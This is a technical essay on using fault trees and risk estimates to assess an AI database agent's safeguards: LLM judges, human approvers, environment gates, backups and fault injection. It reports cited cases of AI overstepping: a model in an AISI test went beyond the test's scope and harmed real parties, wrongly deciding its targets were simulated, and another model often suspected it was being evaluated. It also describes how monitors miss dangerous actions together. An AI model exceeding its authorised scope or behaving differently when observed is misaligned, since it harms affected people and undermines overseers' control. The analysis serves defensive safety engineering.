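Alotaibi and Ahmed have a better measure of difficulty because they recorded how often each request succeeded with no safeguard present. Difficulty measured this way accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards in the main test, 48% with the second method of attack, and 34% on a model that refuses more readily. They had expected the safeguards to share weaknesses because all of them protect the same model. Testing that would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same,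 but their experiment changed both the model and the difficulty of attacking it.

Their study also lacks a useful comparison between different mechanisms. A text filter that used no neural network was meant to provide one, but it blocked almost nothing in the main test. Yang's rules do allow this comparison. On the same 560 actions, every pair of judges had clearly correlated misses, but the rules' misses were not clearly correlated with those of any judge. So whatever made the judges fail together affected the rules much less, at least for the kinds of actions in that test.

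Very different safeguards can still miss the same cases because those cases are difficult. Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, and every safeguard missed more than half of them. On this code, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about midway from complete overlap to independence. The two missed more of the same cases than independence would predict, and most of that excess was associated with difficulty when "review" counted as a catch.

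Ghanem proposes a test that would suit an agent and its judge. Researchers divide the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted independently. A ratio above 1 indicates that the builder and the checker fail together. For the database agent, the company would compare the judge's miss rate on the agent's own dangerous mistakes with its miss rate on planted commands. The planted commands would have to be about as hard to recognise as the real mistakes, because otherwise a high ratio might show only that the company had planted easy ones.

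## What can be quantified

Joint miss rates are one input for calculating the probability of the top event. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but the inputs are harder to find. A company can measure some of them in an afternoon but can hardly measure others at all.

### From minimal cut sets to a probability

An analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events in each minimal cut set, then adds up the results. With K true, the database agent has two minimal cut sets, {M} and {w₀, s₀, j₀, h₀}. All the probabilities here are illustrative:

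| Event | Probability | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| M: the agent mistakes production for a test system | 0.001 | All maintenance tasks |
| w₀: the agent knows that the target is production and proposes deleting it anyway | 0.01 | All maintenance tasks |
| s₀: the agent does not stop to ask | 0.1 | Deletions it proposes knowingly |
| j₀: the judge allows the deletion | 0.1 | Deletions it proposes knowingly |
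| h₀: the approver approves the deletion | 0.1 | Deletions it proposes knowingly |

The probability of the top event is then

P(T) ≈ 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00101,

or about one task in a thousand.

Adding the two results double-counts any task in which both cut sets occur. Engineers call adding them anyway the rare-event approximation. According to Vesely and colleagues, it is usually within 10% of the true value when the total is below 0.1, and any error makes the system look slightly worse than it is. Andrews and Lunt try it on a tree with four minimal cut sets in which every basic event has a probability of 0.1. The sum is 0.121 and the exact answer is about 0.118. The exact calculation subtracts the overlap of every pair of cut sets, adds back the overlap of every three, and so on. A tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets has about five billion pairs, so a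 small error is acceptable to avoid that calculation.

Multiplying probabilities within a cut set is riskier than adding them across cut sets, because only multiplying can make the total too low when events are dependent. If the database agent's self-check, judge and approver all missed exactly the same deletions, the larger cut set would have a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the total would be 0.002 instead of 0.00101. The independence assumption can therefore change this total by at most a factor of about two, because {M} involves no multiplication. Without {M}, it could make the total too low by a factor of 100.

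An analyst who stopped at the first version of the tree would multiply five separate rates. The agent proposes a destructive command in about 1.1% of tasks (M and w₀ together), each of the next three safeguards misses about 10%, and the backups fail 1% of the time:

0.011 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or one task in nine million. The correct total is about 9,000 times higher. A factor of 100 comes from counting on backups that the agent's key can delete, and the remaining factor of about 90 comes from treating M as several unrelated faults.

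Vesely and colleagues give the chance of no failure in n uses as (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on each use. At 0.00101 per task, the database agent has a 64% chance of causing at least one permanent loss in 1,000 tasks, compared with about one in 9,000 at the multiplied rate. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, which is doubtful for M. An inventory entry that misleads the agent once will probably mislead it again, so losses could cluster.

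### Which inputs matter

Nobody knows P(M) to within a few per cent, so the analyst should check how changing it affects the total. The total changes nearly in proportion to P(M), falling to 0.00011 if P(M) is ten times lower and rising to 0.01001 if it is ten times higher. Changing h₀ by the same factor has little effect. The total is 0.001001 if the approver misses 1% of correctly described deletions and 0.0011 if the approver misses all of them. Vesely and colleagues recommend this kind of check, with a high and a low value for each uncertain event. If the total barely changes, the event needs no further attention.

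Importance measures quantify the same idea. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it has occurred, given that the top event has. For M, this is 0.001 / 0.00101, or 99%. The Birnbaum importance of an event is the probability that the other events are in a state where this one decides whether the top event occurs. It equals the probability of the top event if this event occurs, minus the probability if it does not.

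| Event | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|
| M | 99% | 0.99999 |
| w₀ | 1% | 0.000999 |
| s₀, j₀ or h₀ (each) | 1% | 0.0000999 |

The Fussell-Vesely figures add up to more than 100% because four of the events belong to the same cut set. An event's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own probability. If P(M) were 0.00001 instead of 0.001, M's Fussell-Vesely importance would drop to 50%, but its Birnbaum importance would stay at 0.99999. The Fussell-Vesely figure is therefore more useful for explaining the present risk, and the Birnbaum figure for warning readers what happens if an estimate is too optimistic.

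The table has no row for K because the analyst fixed it as true. If K had been included as an event with a probability of 1, its Fussell-Vesely importance would have been 100%, since every loss in this calculation involves a key that can delete the backups. A company that used the table to decide what to change would overlook that permission.

M's 99% share also depends on the other safeguards failing independently. If they were as dependent as the three safeguards in the opening example, which together missed 4% of harmful actions, the larger cut set would have a probability of 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, and M's share would fall to 71%. The share cannot fall below half with these inputs, so M stays at the top of the list even if the independence assumption is badly wrong.

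### What a company can measure by planting commands

The last three probabilities in the first table are shares of harmful commands, so a company can estimate them by planting such commands and counting how many get through. It cannot estimate M or w₀ this way, because planting a command creates the event whose frequency the company wants to know.

Miss rates for judges and rules are the easiest to obtain. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested several checkers on errors planted in the records of agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%, with an interval of 95–98%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.29 × 0.13 = 3.8% of the errors, which is close to the measured 3%.

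The same study also shows how an average can mislead. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the planted errors, more than either the rules or the judges alone, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. If a fault tree includes skipping the laboratory check as a basic event, the relevant miss rate for the grader is 100%, not the 9% average across all planted errors.

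A miss rate also depends on the tests used to measure it. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that rules judged 95.4% of 630 agent actions correctly and missed 6.1% of the harmful ones. On an outside test set made up mainly of attacks whose danger lies in their intent, the same kind of rules were right only 48.1% of the time. An analyst who assigns a value to j₀ should therefore record the test set, the model version and how the testers counted answers such as "review".

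Human error rates can also be measured, and the illustrative value of 0.1 for h₀ is probably far too low. Replacing it with the 86% from Anthropic's study of planted commands raises the total only from 0.00101 to 0.00109. A company that carefully studied its approvers would therefore get a much better value for h₀ but almost the same total. The study would be more useful if the company had already dealt with M, because the same change in h₀ makes the larger cut set nearly nine times as likely. Any such study would also have to state the approver's workload.

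If testers have given the same cases to several safeguards, as Yang did, the analyst should use the measured joint miss rate instead of the product of the individual miss rates.

Backups need a different formula because they deteriorate over time rather than failing when somebody uses them. Vesely and colleagues show that if a component fails unnoticed at a constant rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of T, it is out of order about λT/2 of the time on average. If backups silently become unreadable about once every four years and the company tests them monthly, λ is 1/48 per month and the backups are unusable about 1% of the time, which is where a value like b₀ = 0.01 might come from. With yearly tests, the figure would be nearer 12%.

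Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, combine such measurements in a shorter formula:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity.

They argue that companies concentrate on making failures rarer and neglect the middle term, which depends on things engineers can design and measure, such as how quickly somebody can stop the system. The argument is sensible, but a single middle term can hide a common cause. The database agent proposes a destructive command in about 1.1% of tasks, and roughly 9% of those commands lead to a permanent loss. That 9% is an average over two very different groups. Every command that results from M gets through, while only one in a thousand of the others does. If the share of commands resulting from M changed, the 9% would change too, even if every safeguard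 worked exactly as before.

Srivastava and Sah's main example also shows how easily a formula can produce a number that nobody has measured. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. Srivastava and Sah set this loss equal to P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98. But the formula gives the average loss over many installations, not the loss from a single failure. A firm with a 1% chance of failure would also lose $440 million if the failure occurred.

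### Failures too rare to count

For P(M), the company has to watch the agent do ordinary work and wait for mistakes. If it sees none, the formula for repeated use gives an upper limit. The chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

3,000 trials without a mistake support the claim that P(M) is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such trials. A single mistake raises the upper bound on P(M) to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the company would then need roughly 470,000 trials to show that P(M) is below one in 100,000.

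Software can run that many trials. If each takes ten minutes, a thousand copies of the agent would finish 300,000 in about two days. Making the trials representative is harder. Suppose the company writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times. If the agent's mistake depends mostly on details of the scenario, such as the server's name, the repeats add very little information. The evidence supports a bound closer to 3/300, or 1%, than to one in 100,000.

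The company's own history is representative but short. After 1,000 tasks without a loss, the upper bound on the loss rate is still 0.3%, three times the calculated total.

Estimates of the mistake rate also depend on how many mistakes are detected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a monitor to find cheating by models during tests and checked it against cheating that people had identified. AISI still describes its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a detector catches only a share d of the mistakes, the upper bound on the mistake rate after n trials with no detected mistakes rises from 3/n to 3/(d·n). With a detector that catches 80% of mistakes, 300,000 such trials show only that the rate is below one in 80,000.

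Common failures are easier to count, but small samples still leave a wide margin of error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11–35%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The interval accounts only for sampling error. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models, so the rate could be very different under other conditions.

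The follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation and raises a more basic problem for measuring M. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated, which resembles mistaking production for a test system. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers.

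To estimate P(M), it is safer to count what the agent does with each server than to show it a list of servers and ask which are in production. If the agent's answers and actions can differ this much, an estimate based on its answers could be far too low. It is also unclear where cases in which the two differ belong in the tree. An agent that can say the target is real looks like an example of w₀, but if it tells the judge that the target is only a simulation, the judge receives the same false description as under M.

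### From the test to the deployment

The 3/n bound applies only to tasks like those in the trials, done by the same agent. If a company acquires a competitor and inherits servers with unfamiliar names, thousands of clean trials on the old servers would be weak evidence about the new ones. Miss rates in Yang's tests also changed a lot between model versions, so an old rate is at best a starting estimate for the next version. If the company replaces the model every few months, it may have to repeat the trials each time.

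An opponent undermines the estimate more than either change does, because the opponent picks the tasks and can repeat any that mislead the agent. The agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

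### How far to trust the total

Vesely and colleagues did not expect exact answers even for hardware. They write that "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)" and care mainly about the order of magnitude. In their sample data, a pump fails to start about once in 1,000 attempts, with a range from three in 10,000 to three in 1,000. A tenfold range for a pump suggests that a hundredfold range for an agent's misjudgment is not too cautious.

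Their advice to use totals for relative rather than absolute evaluation concerns trees with no single point of failure. The database agent's total has a different weakness, which is that it is only about as reliable as the estimate of P(M), and that could be little more than a guess. The ranking of contributors depends less on that estimate. If the other events are independent, M remains the largest contributor unless P(M) is below 0.00001, a hundred times lower than the illustrative value.

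An analyst can carry the uncertainty through the calculation instead of choosing one value. Vesely and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is. Including the uncertainty can also change the central estimate. Suppose the analyst's best guess for P(M) is 0.001, with a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten either way, and a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. The average over the possible values is then about 0.0027, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. A company that used only the best guess would expect fewer than half as many losses as it should.

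Proposals to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the wider discipline that uses fault trees in nuclear power and spaceflight, start from this uncertainty. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They want numbers so that risks can be compared, but they doubt that the usual methods can supply them. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way, and new training may change how it makes decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues also think an AI system can fail in new ways that no diagram includes.

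The objection about parts is weaker for a deployment than for a model. The database agent's tree does not break the language model into parts, and the judge, the credentials and the backups are separate components that engineers can test. The objection about change is harder to answer, because a value for P(M) is valid only for one model, one prompt and one set of tasks. Engineers should record all three in the tree with the value, along with a date.

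Some developers describe the likelihood of the rarest failures in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Such wording avoids false precision, but a reader cannot multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely", or tell whether two assessors who both chose "unlikely" agree. A range such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000" implies only slightly more precision and is much easier to check.

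Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what the field still lacks. Four of the gaps bear directly on a fault tree for an agent:

- **Outcomes to check against.** Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented.
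- **Dependence between inputs.** Most current models assume that there is none. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45.
- **Coverage.** A model that includes only some of the ways to cause harm gives a lower bound on the risk, however good its inputs are.
- **Suitable tests.** Researchers design most evaluations to compare models under controlled conditions, so the results do not translate directly into the probabilities that a risk model needs.

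Jackson and colleagues are mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. A company with a database agent is in a better position on the first point, because it can log each time the judge or the approver stops a deletion and see within months whether w₀ is close to its estimate. M is still the exception, because nothing in this design stops the commands it produces, so there are no near misses to log.

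Workshop participants wanted assessors to record every assumption and its evidence, and to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a more capable AI system, not only on a fixed schedule. They also preferred several rough models to one elaborate model. If two models disagree about the expected damage but rank the possible remedies in the same order, a company can act on the ranking. Adding detail can make a model worse when the data are poor, since every new input is another guess.

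Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, propose managing risk mostly without probabilities. Probabilistic assessment requires a list of everything that might go wrong, with estimates of how often each failure would occur and how much harm it would do. They consider this impractical for systems built on language models, particularly when an opponent adapts to the defender's actions. They offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, the military and other fields that don't require such a list. Some limit damage in advance, as firebreaks and fail-safe designs do. Others detect trouble early, mislead an opponent, or spread a risky decision over several stages. The catalogue also includes fault tree analysis as a way to find hazards without calculation.

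The appeal is clear in the database agent's case, where removing its power to delete backups is a good idea whether P(M) is one in 100 or one in 100,000, and deciding to do so doesn't require 300,000 trials. But the evidence for the catalogue as a whole is thin. In an earlier study of a system that had problems with false answers, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and another 31% were already in use or under consideration. These were reviewers' opinions, and the study did not consider opponents.

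A project with a long list of good ideas still has to choose which ones to pay for. Gutfraind and Bier narrow the list by asking how much is at stake, what resources the project has and whether it faces opponents, which they say can reduce it to a few dozen ideas. They accept that probabilities may allow cheaper choices once there are enough data. Until then, a rough ranking can help with the choice. An analyst who knows P(M) only to within a factor of ten in either direction can still tell the company that a better-trained approver would remove no more than about a tenth of the risk.

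## Removing a single point of failure and testing the repair

Almost all of the database agent's calculated total of 0.00101 comes from M, so a useful repair has to stop the commands M produces or make their damage reversible. The probabilities below are again illustrative.

### Comparing repairs

Suppose the company adds a second LLM judge that reads the same description as the first. It misses 10% of correctly described deletions, independently of the other safeguards. M gets past this judge too, so only the larger minimal cut set shrinks:

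0.001 + (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001001.

The company now pays for another model call on every deletion and has reduced its risk by less than 1%.

Anthropic's study of planted commands shows a similarly small gain from a second reviewer. The judge allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through.

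A better repair is an environment gate, which is ordinary code that runs before every deletion (and has nothing to do with the AND and OR gates in the tree). It ignores the agent's description, looks up the target in the company's infrastructure records, and refuses to delete anything in production. Let g be the event that this gate wrongly allows a deletion although the records are correct, perhaps because of a bug. If g has a probability of 0.01, then

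T = (M + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀)·g = M·g + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀·g,

and the total is 0.00001 + 0.0000001 = 0.0000101, a hundredth of the original. The single point of failure {M} has become {M, g}.

The company could instead keep its backups under a key that the agent does not have. That makes K false, so the data is lost only if the backups are also unreadable (b₀, with a probability of 0.01). Without the gate, the total is again 0.0000101. But the agent would still delete a production database about once in a thousand tasks, and the company would have to restore it each time, which the total does not account for.

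### A mislabelled production system

The gate is a new part of the deployment, so it needs its own row in the dependency table:

| Part | What it reads | Who wrote that input | Model that runs it | Credential | Who configured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment gate | Label in the server inventory | Platform team | None | Read-only inventory key | Platform team |

The agent also reads the platform team's inventory. Let L be the event that the inventory lists a production system as a test system, with a probability of 0.0001. The agent believes the label and passes the error on to the judge and the approver. The gate then looks up the same label and allows the deletion. If M now covers only mistakes about correctly labelled systems, the formula is

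T = (L + M + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀)·(L + g) = L + M·g + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀·g.

{L} is a new single point of failure, and the total rises to about 0.00011. The gate is still worth having, but it makes the deployment about ten times safer rather than a hundred times.

| Design | Total without L | Total with L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00101 | 0.00111 |
| Second judge, same description | 0.001001 | 0.001101 |
| Environment gate | 0.0000101 | 0.00011 |
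| Backups beyond the agent's reach | 0.0000101 | 0.0000111 |
| Gate and backups | 0.0000001 | 0.0000011 |

Once the tree includes L, the backups do better than the gate because their schedule covers every server, whatever its label. Without L, the two looked equally good. If the backup schedule relied on the labels too, the total for either of the last two designs would be at least 0.0001.

Records don't always match the system they describe. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) sorts 22 incidents in a live agent system into five classes. Eight belong to a class in which the system's declared state differed from its actual state. This class covers skipped deployment or registration steps and faulty diagnostic tools.

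One way to deal with L is to have the gate also check whether customers' applications have connected to the database in the past week. A wrong label alone would then not be enough to cause the failure. The connection log would need a row too, because whoever maintains the inventory might also decide which servers the log covers.

### Changes that break a shared cause

The gate works against M because its information does not come from the agent. Reviewers can get the same benefit if software shows them raw evidence, such as the exact target of the command, the target's inventory entry and its recent connections. Anthropic now gives its judge some evidence of this kind. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the judge receives the current state of the code repository, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public or private.

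Anthropic added this kind of context after Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic examples. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved judge caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The judge's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

However, when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tools' outputs in what the judge saw, the judge did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Without them, though, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up a target or invented it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, so better evidence about the target would not have corrected them.

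*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) splits the work between two agents with different tools. The first passes its output to the second as structured data, which removes persuasive wording. This could help against an agent that argues for a harmful action, but a field that wrongly lists the environment as "test" would still pass through.

Persuasive text cannot change how a fixed rule outside the model is applied. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at Nuro, an autonomous driving company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, and let the judge decide about the rest. The database agent's company can't forbid all deletions, so its rule needs a condition based on a trustworthy input.

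Fixed rules also block legitimate work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that deterministic defences can provably block unsafe actions but "currently appear costly". For comparison, Anthropic's judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and the agent could usually continue another way.

Separate credentials limit the damage no matter what the agent believes. The company can give the agent a key that works only on test systems, or have a trusted program, called a broker, hold the keys and make calls on the agent's behalf. The agent must also be unable to find another key. The PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file. If the hosting provider uses the inventory's labels to decide which systems count as test systems, L also defeats the restricted key.

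Making an action recoverable is often the easiest repair. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without consulting the judge because developers can review the changes through version control. For databases, the company could split deletion into two steps, disconnecting the database at once and erasing it a week later. If the database was live, its users would notice quickly and somebody could reconnect it. This would work against both M and L, provided the agent cannot trigger the second step early, but users would still have an outage and the company would have to store the database for an extra week.

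### A supervisor that enforces the order of actions

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, describe a supervisor that decides whether an action may happen now, given what has already happened. It uses a Petri net, a model in which actions consume and produce marks. A human approval produces one mark and a deployment consumes it, so

number of deployments ≤ number of approvals.

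An agent cannot reuse an old approval, however it words the request. An approval mark can also include a digital fingerprint of the approved item, so that the agent cannot use the approval for anything else.

Gu and Zhu tested the supervisor on a simulated agent that releases software, with 10,000 episodes per setting. A script played the agent and sometimes proposed a step too early. When nothing checked the proposals, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment even without an attack. A classifier that looked only for malicious instructions did no better when there was no attack. With the supervisor, there were no unauthorised deployments. It refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per episode, and each refusal required another model call. The script always carried on after a refusal, but a real agent might abandon the task.

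The supervisor does not cover harmful details inside a permitted call, data leaks through permitted actions, or a person's approval of the wrong thing. M therefore gets past it, because the approver approves deleting a supposed test copy and the agent uses that approval for exactly that item.

Gu and Zhu prove that the supervisor keeps the system safe under four assumptions, one of which is that the software matches each tool call to the right action in the net. In their example, this assumption fails when the software treats a call to delete the production database as an action on the staging database. This is the same kind of error as L, and they consider the matching software the part most prone to mistakes.

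They also found a flaw in the release process. If nobody can stop a release once it has started, a safe supervisor could never permit one, because an incident could freeze releases while it is under way. Splitting the release into a staging step and a publishing step solves the problem because the supervisor can refuse the publishing step. Two-step deletion has the same advantage.

### Forcing the misjudgment to be true

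The totals above assume that each safeguard behaves as the tree predicts. Engineers can test this by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault and recording what happens. For the database agent, the test might go as follows:

1. Build a copy of the system with invented data and no access to the real one.
2. Run the maintenance task several times without a fault, for comparison.
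3. Force M by altering the inventory's reply to the agent, so that a production server appears to be a test system. Leave the inventory itself correct.
4. Record what every safeguard receives and decides, even if another safeguard has already refused the command.
5. Let the command run if the safeguards allow it, and try to restore the data.
6. Repeat the test with the inventory itself altered, which forces L.

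Forcing an event replaces its probability with 1, so the tree makes definite predictions:

| Design | M forced | L forced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Data lost in every run | Data lost in every run |
| Environment gate | Gate refuses in 99% of runs | Data lost in every run |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | Data deleted, then restored in 99% of runs | Same |

If the judge refuses some of the commands, the tree is too pessimistic and needs an event for the judge's failure to notice the error. If the gate allows far more than 1% of them, it probably depends on something missing from the table. About 300 runs without a miss would support a value of g below 0.01, by the earlier formula for failures too rare to count. Like planted commands, the test cannot estimate P(M) or P(L).

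The copy also has to resemble the real system. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a development environment that was more permissive than production. Engineers tested a fix only in development and released it broken twice in one day.

False data can cause trouble if it escapes the test. The fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds a header to every response it alters. A similar marker would help engineers find stray test data, but the agent should not see the marker, since it would reveal the fault.

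### Published fault injection on agents

Developers rarely run tests of this kind. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. It adds that agent frameworks seldom provide a way to inject faults.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to forcing M and L. It put false information into tool results in 1,191 runs of simulated airline and retail tasks, using five agent configurations. In one type of fault, the tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again.

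In the main set of 141 runs with this fault, 101 agents relied on the false report. Only 17 of those had seen the contradicting record before they first used the report. Another 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never saw it. It would be wrong to count all 101 as failures to heed evidence, because most had not seen the record when they first used the report. A test of the database agent should also record whether the judge or the approver had the correct label before deciding.

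He and colleagues then changed the true record to agree with the false report, much as L makes the inventory agree with the agent. The number of runs that relied on the falsehood rose from 47 of 56 to all 56. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to reread the reservation raised the number from 76 of 115 to all 115.

The agents sometimes relied on false information even when they could see evidence against it. In another fault, the tool's reply gave a return date that conflicted with the outbound flight listed in the same reply, and the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. A reviewer who receives raw evidence may need an explicit instruction to compare it with the request.

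Automated analysis of the transcripts was also unreliable. The best method that He and colleagues tried was only 51% accurate at finding the exact step where an agent first relied on the fault. Having each safeguard log its own decision is safer than asking a model to reconstruct it later.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replays an identical fault before and after a repair, keeping every earlier tool response the same. Its 120 scenarios cover 12 types of fault, and five agent configurations passed between 77 and 105 of them. On the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but the rate for out-of-date information stayed at three or four in ten with every repair tested. Asking the same source again can fix a missing answer but not a wrong one. A second judge with the same description achieves little for the same reason.

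Engineers can insert a fault just before the safeguard they want to test instead of waiting for one to reach it. Ghosh and colleagues inserted attacks between the components of a research assistant in 2,310 runs and took measurements at three later stages. Attacks hidden in search results grew weaker as the last two stages reduced the average risk score by 68% and 65%, but harmful requests from the user grew stronger. An equivalent test for the database agent would put the false description straight into the judge's input.

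Agents behave differently from run to run, so one faulted run proves little. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) pairs each run that contains a wrong tool argument with a clean run of the same task. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) repeats both kinds of run, with 8–13 clean runs and 15–25 faulted runs for each of 218 tasks. Its faults are flipped bits in the model's weights, which are very different from a misjudgment about a server. Still, repeating the database agent's clean and faulted runs in the same way would show whether its safeguards fail because of M or would sometimes have failed anyway.

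Mazumder and Lia inject one fault at a time, which is the right test for a single point of failure. Once the gate is in place, the company also needs to force M and disable the gate in the same run to learn whether anything else stops the deletion.
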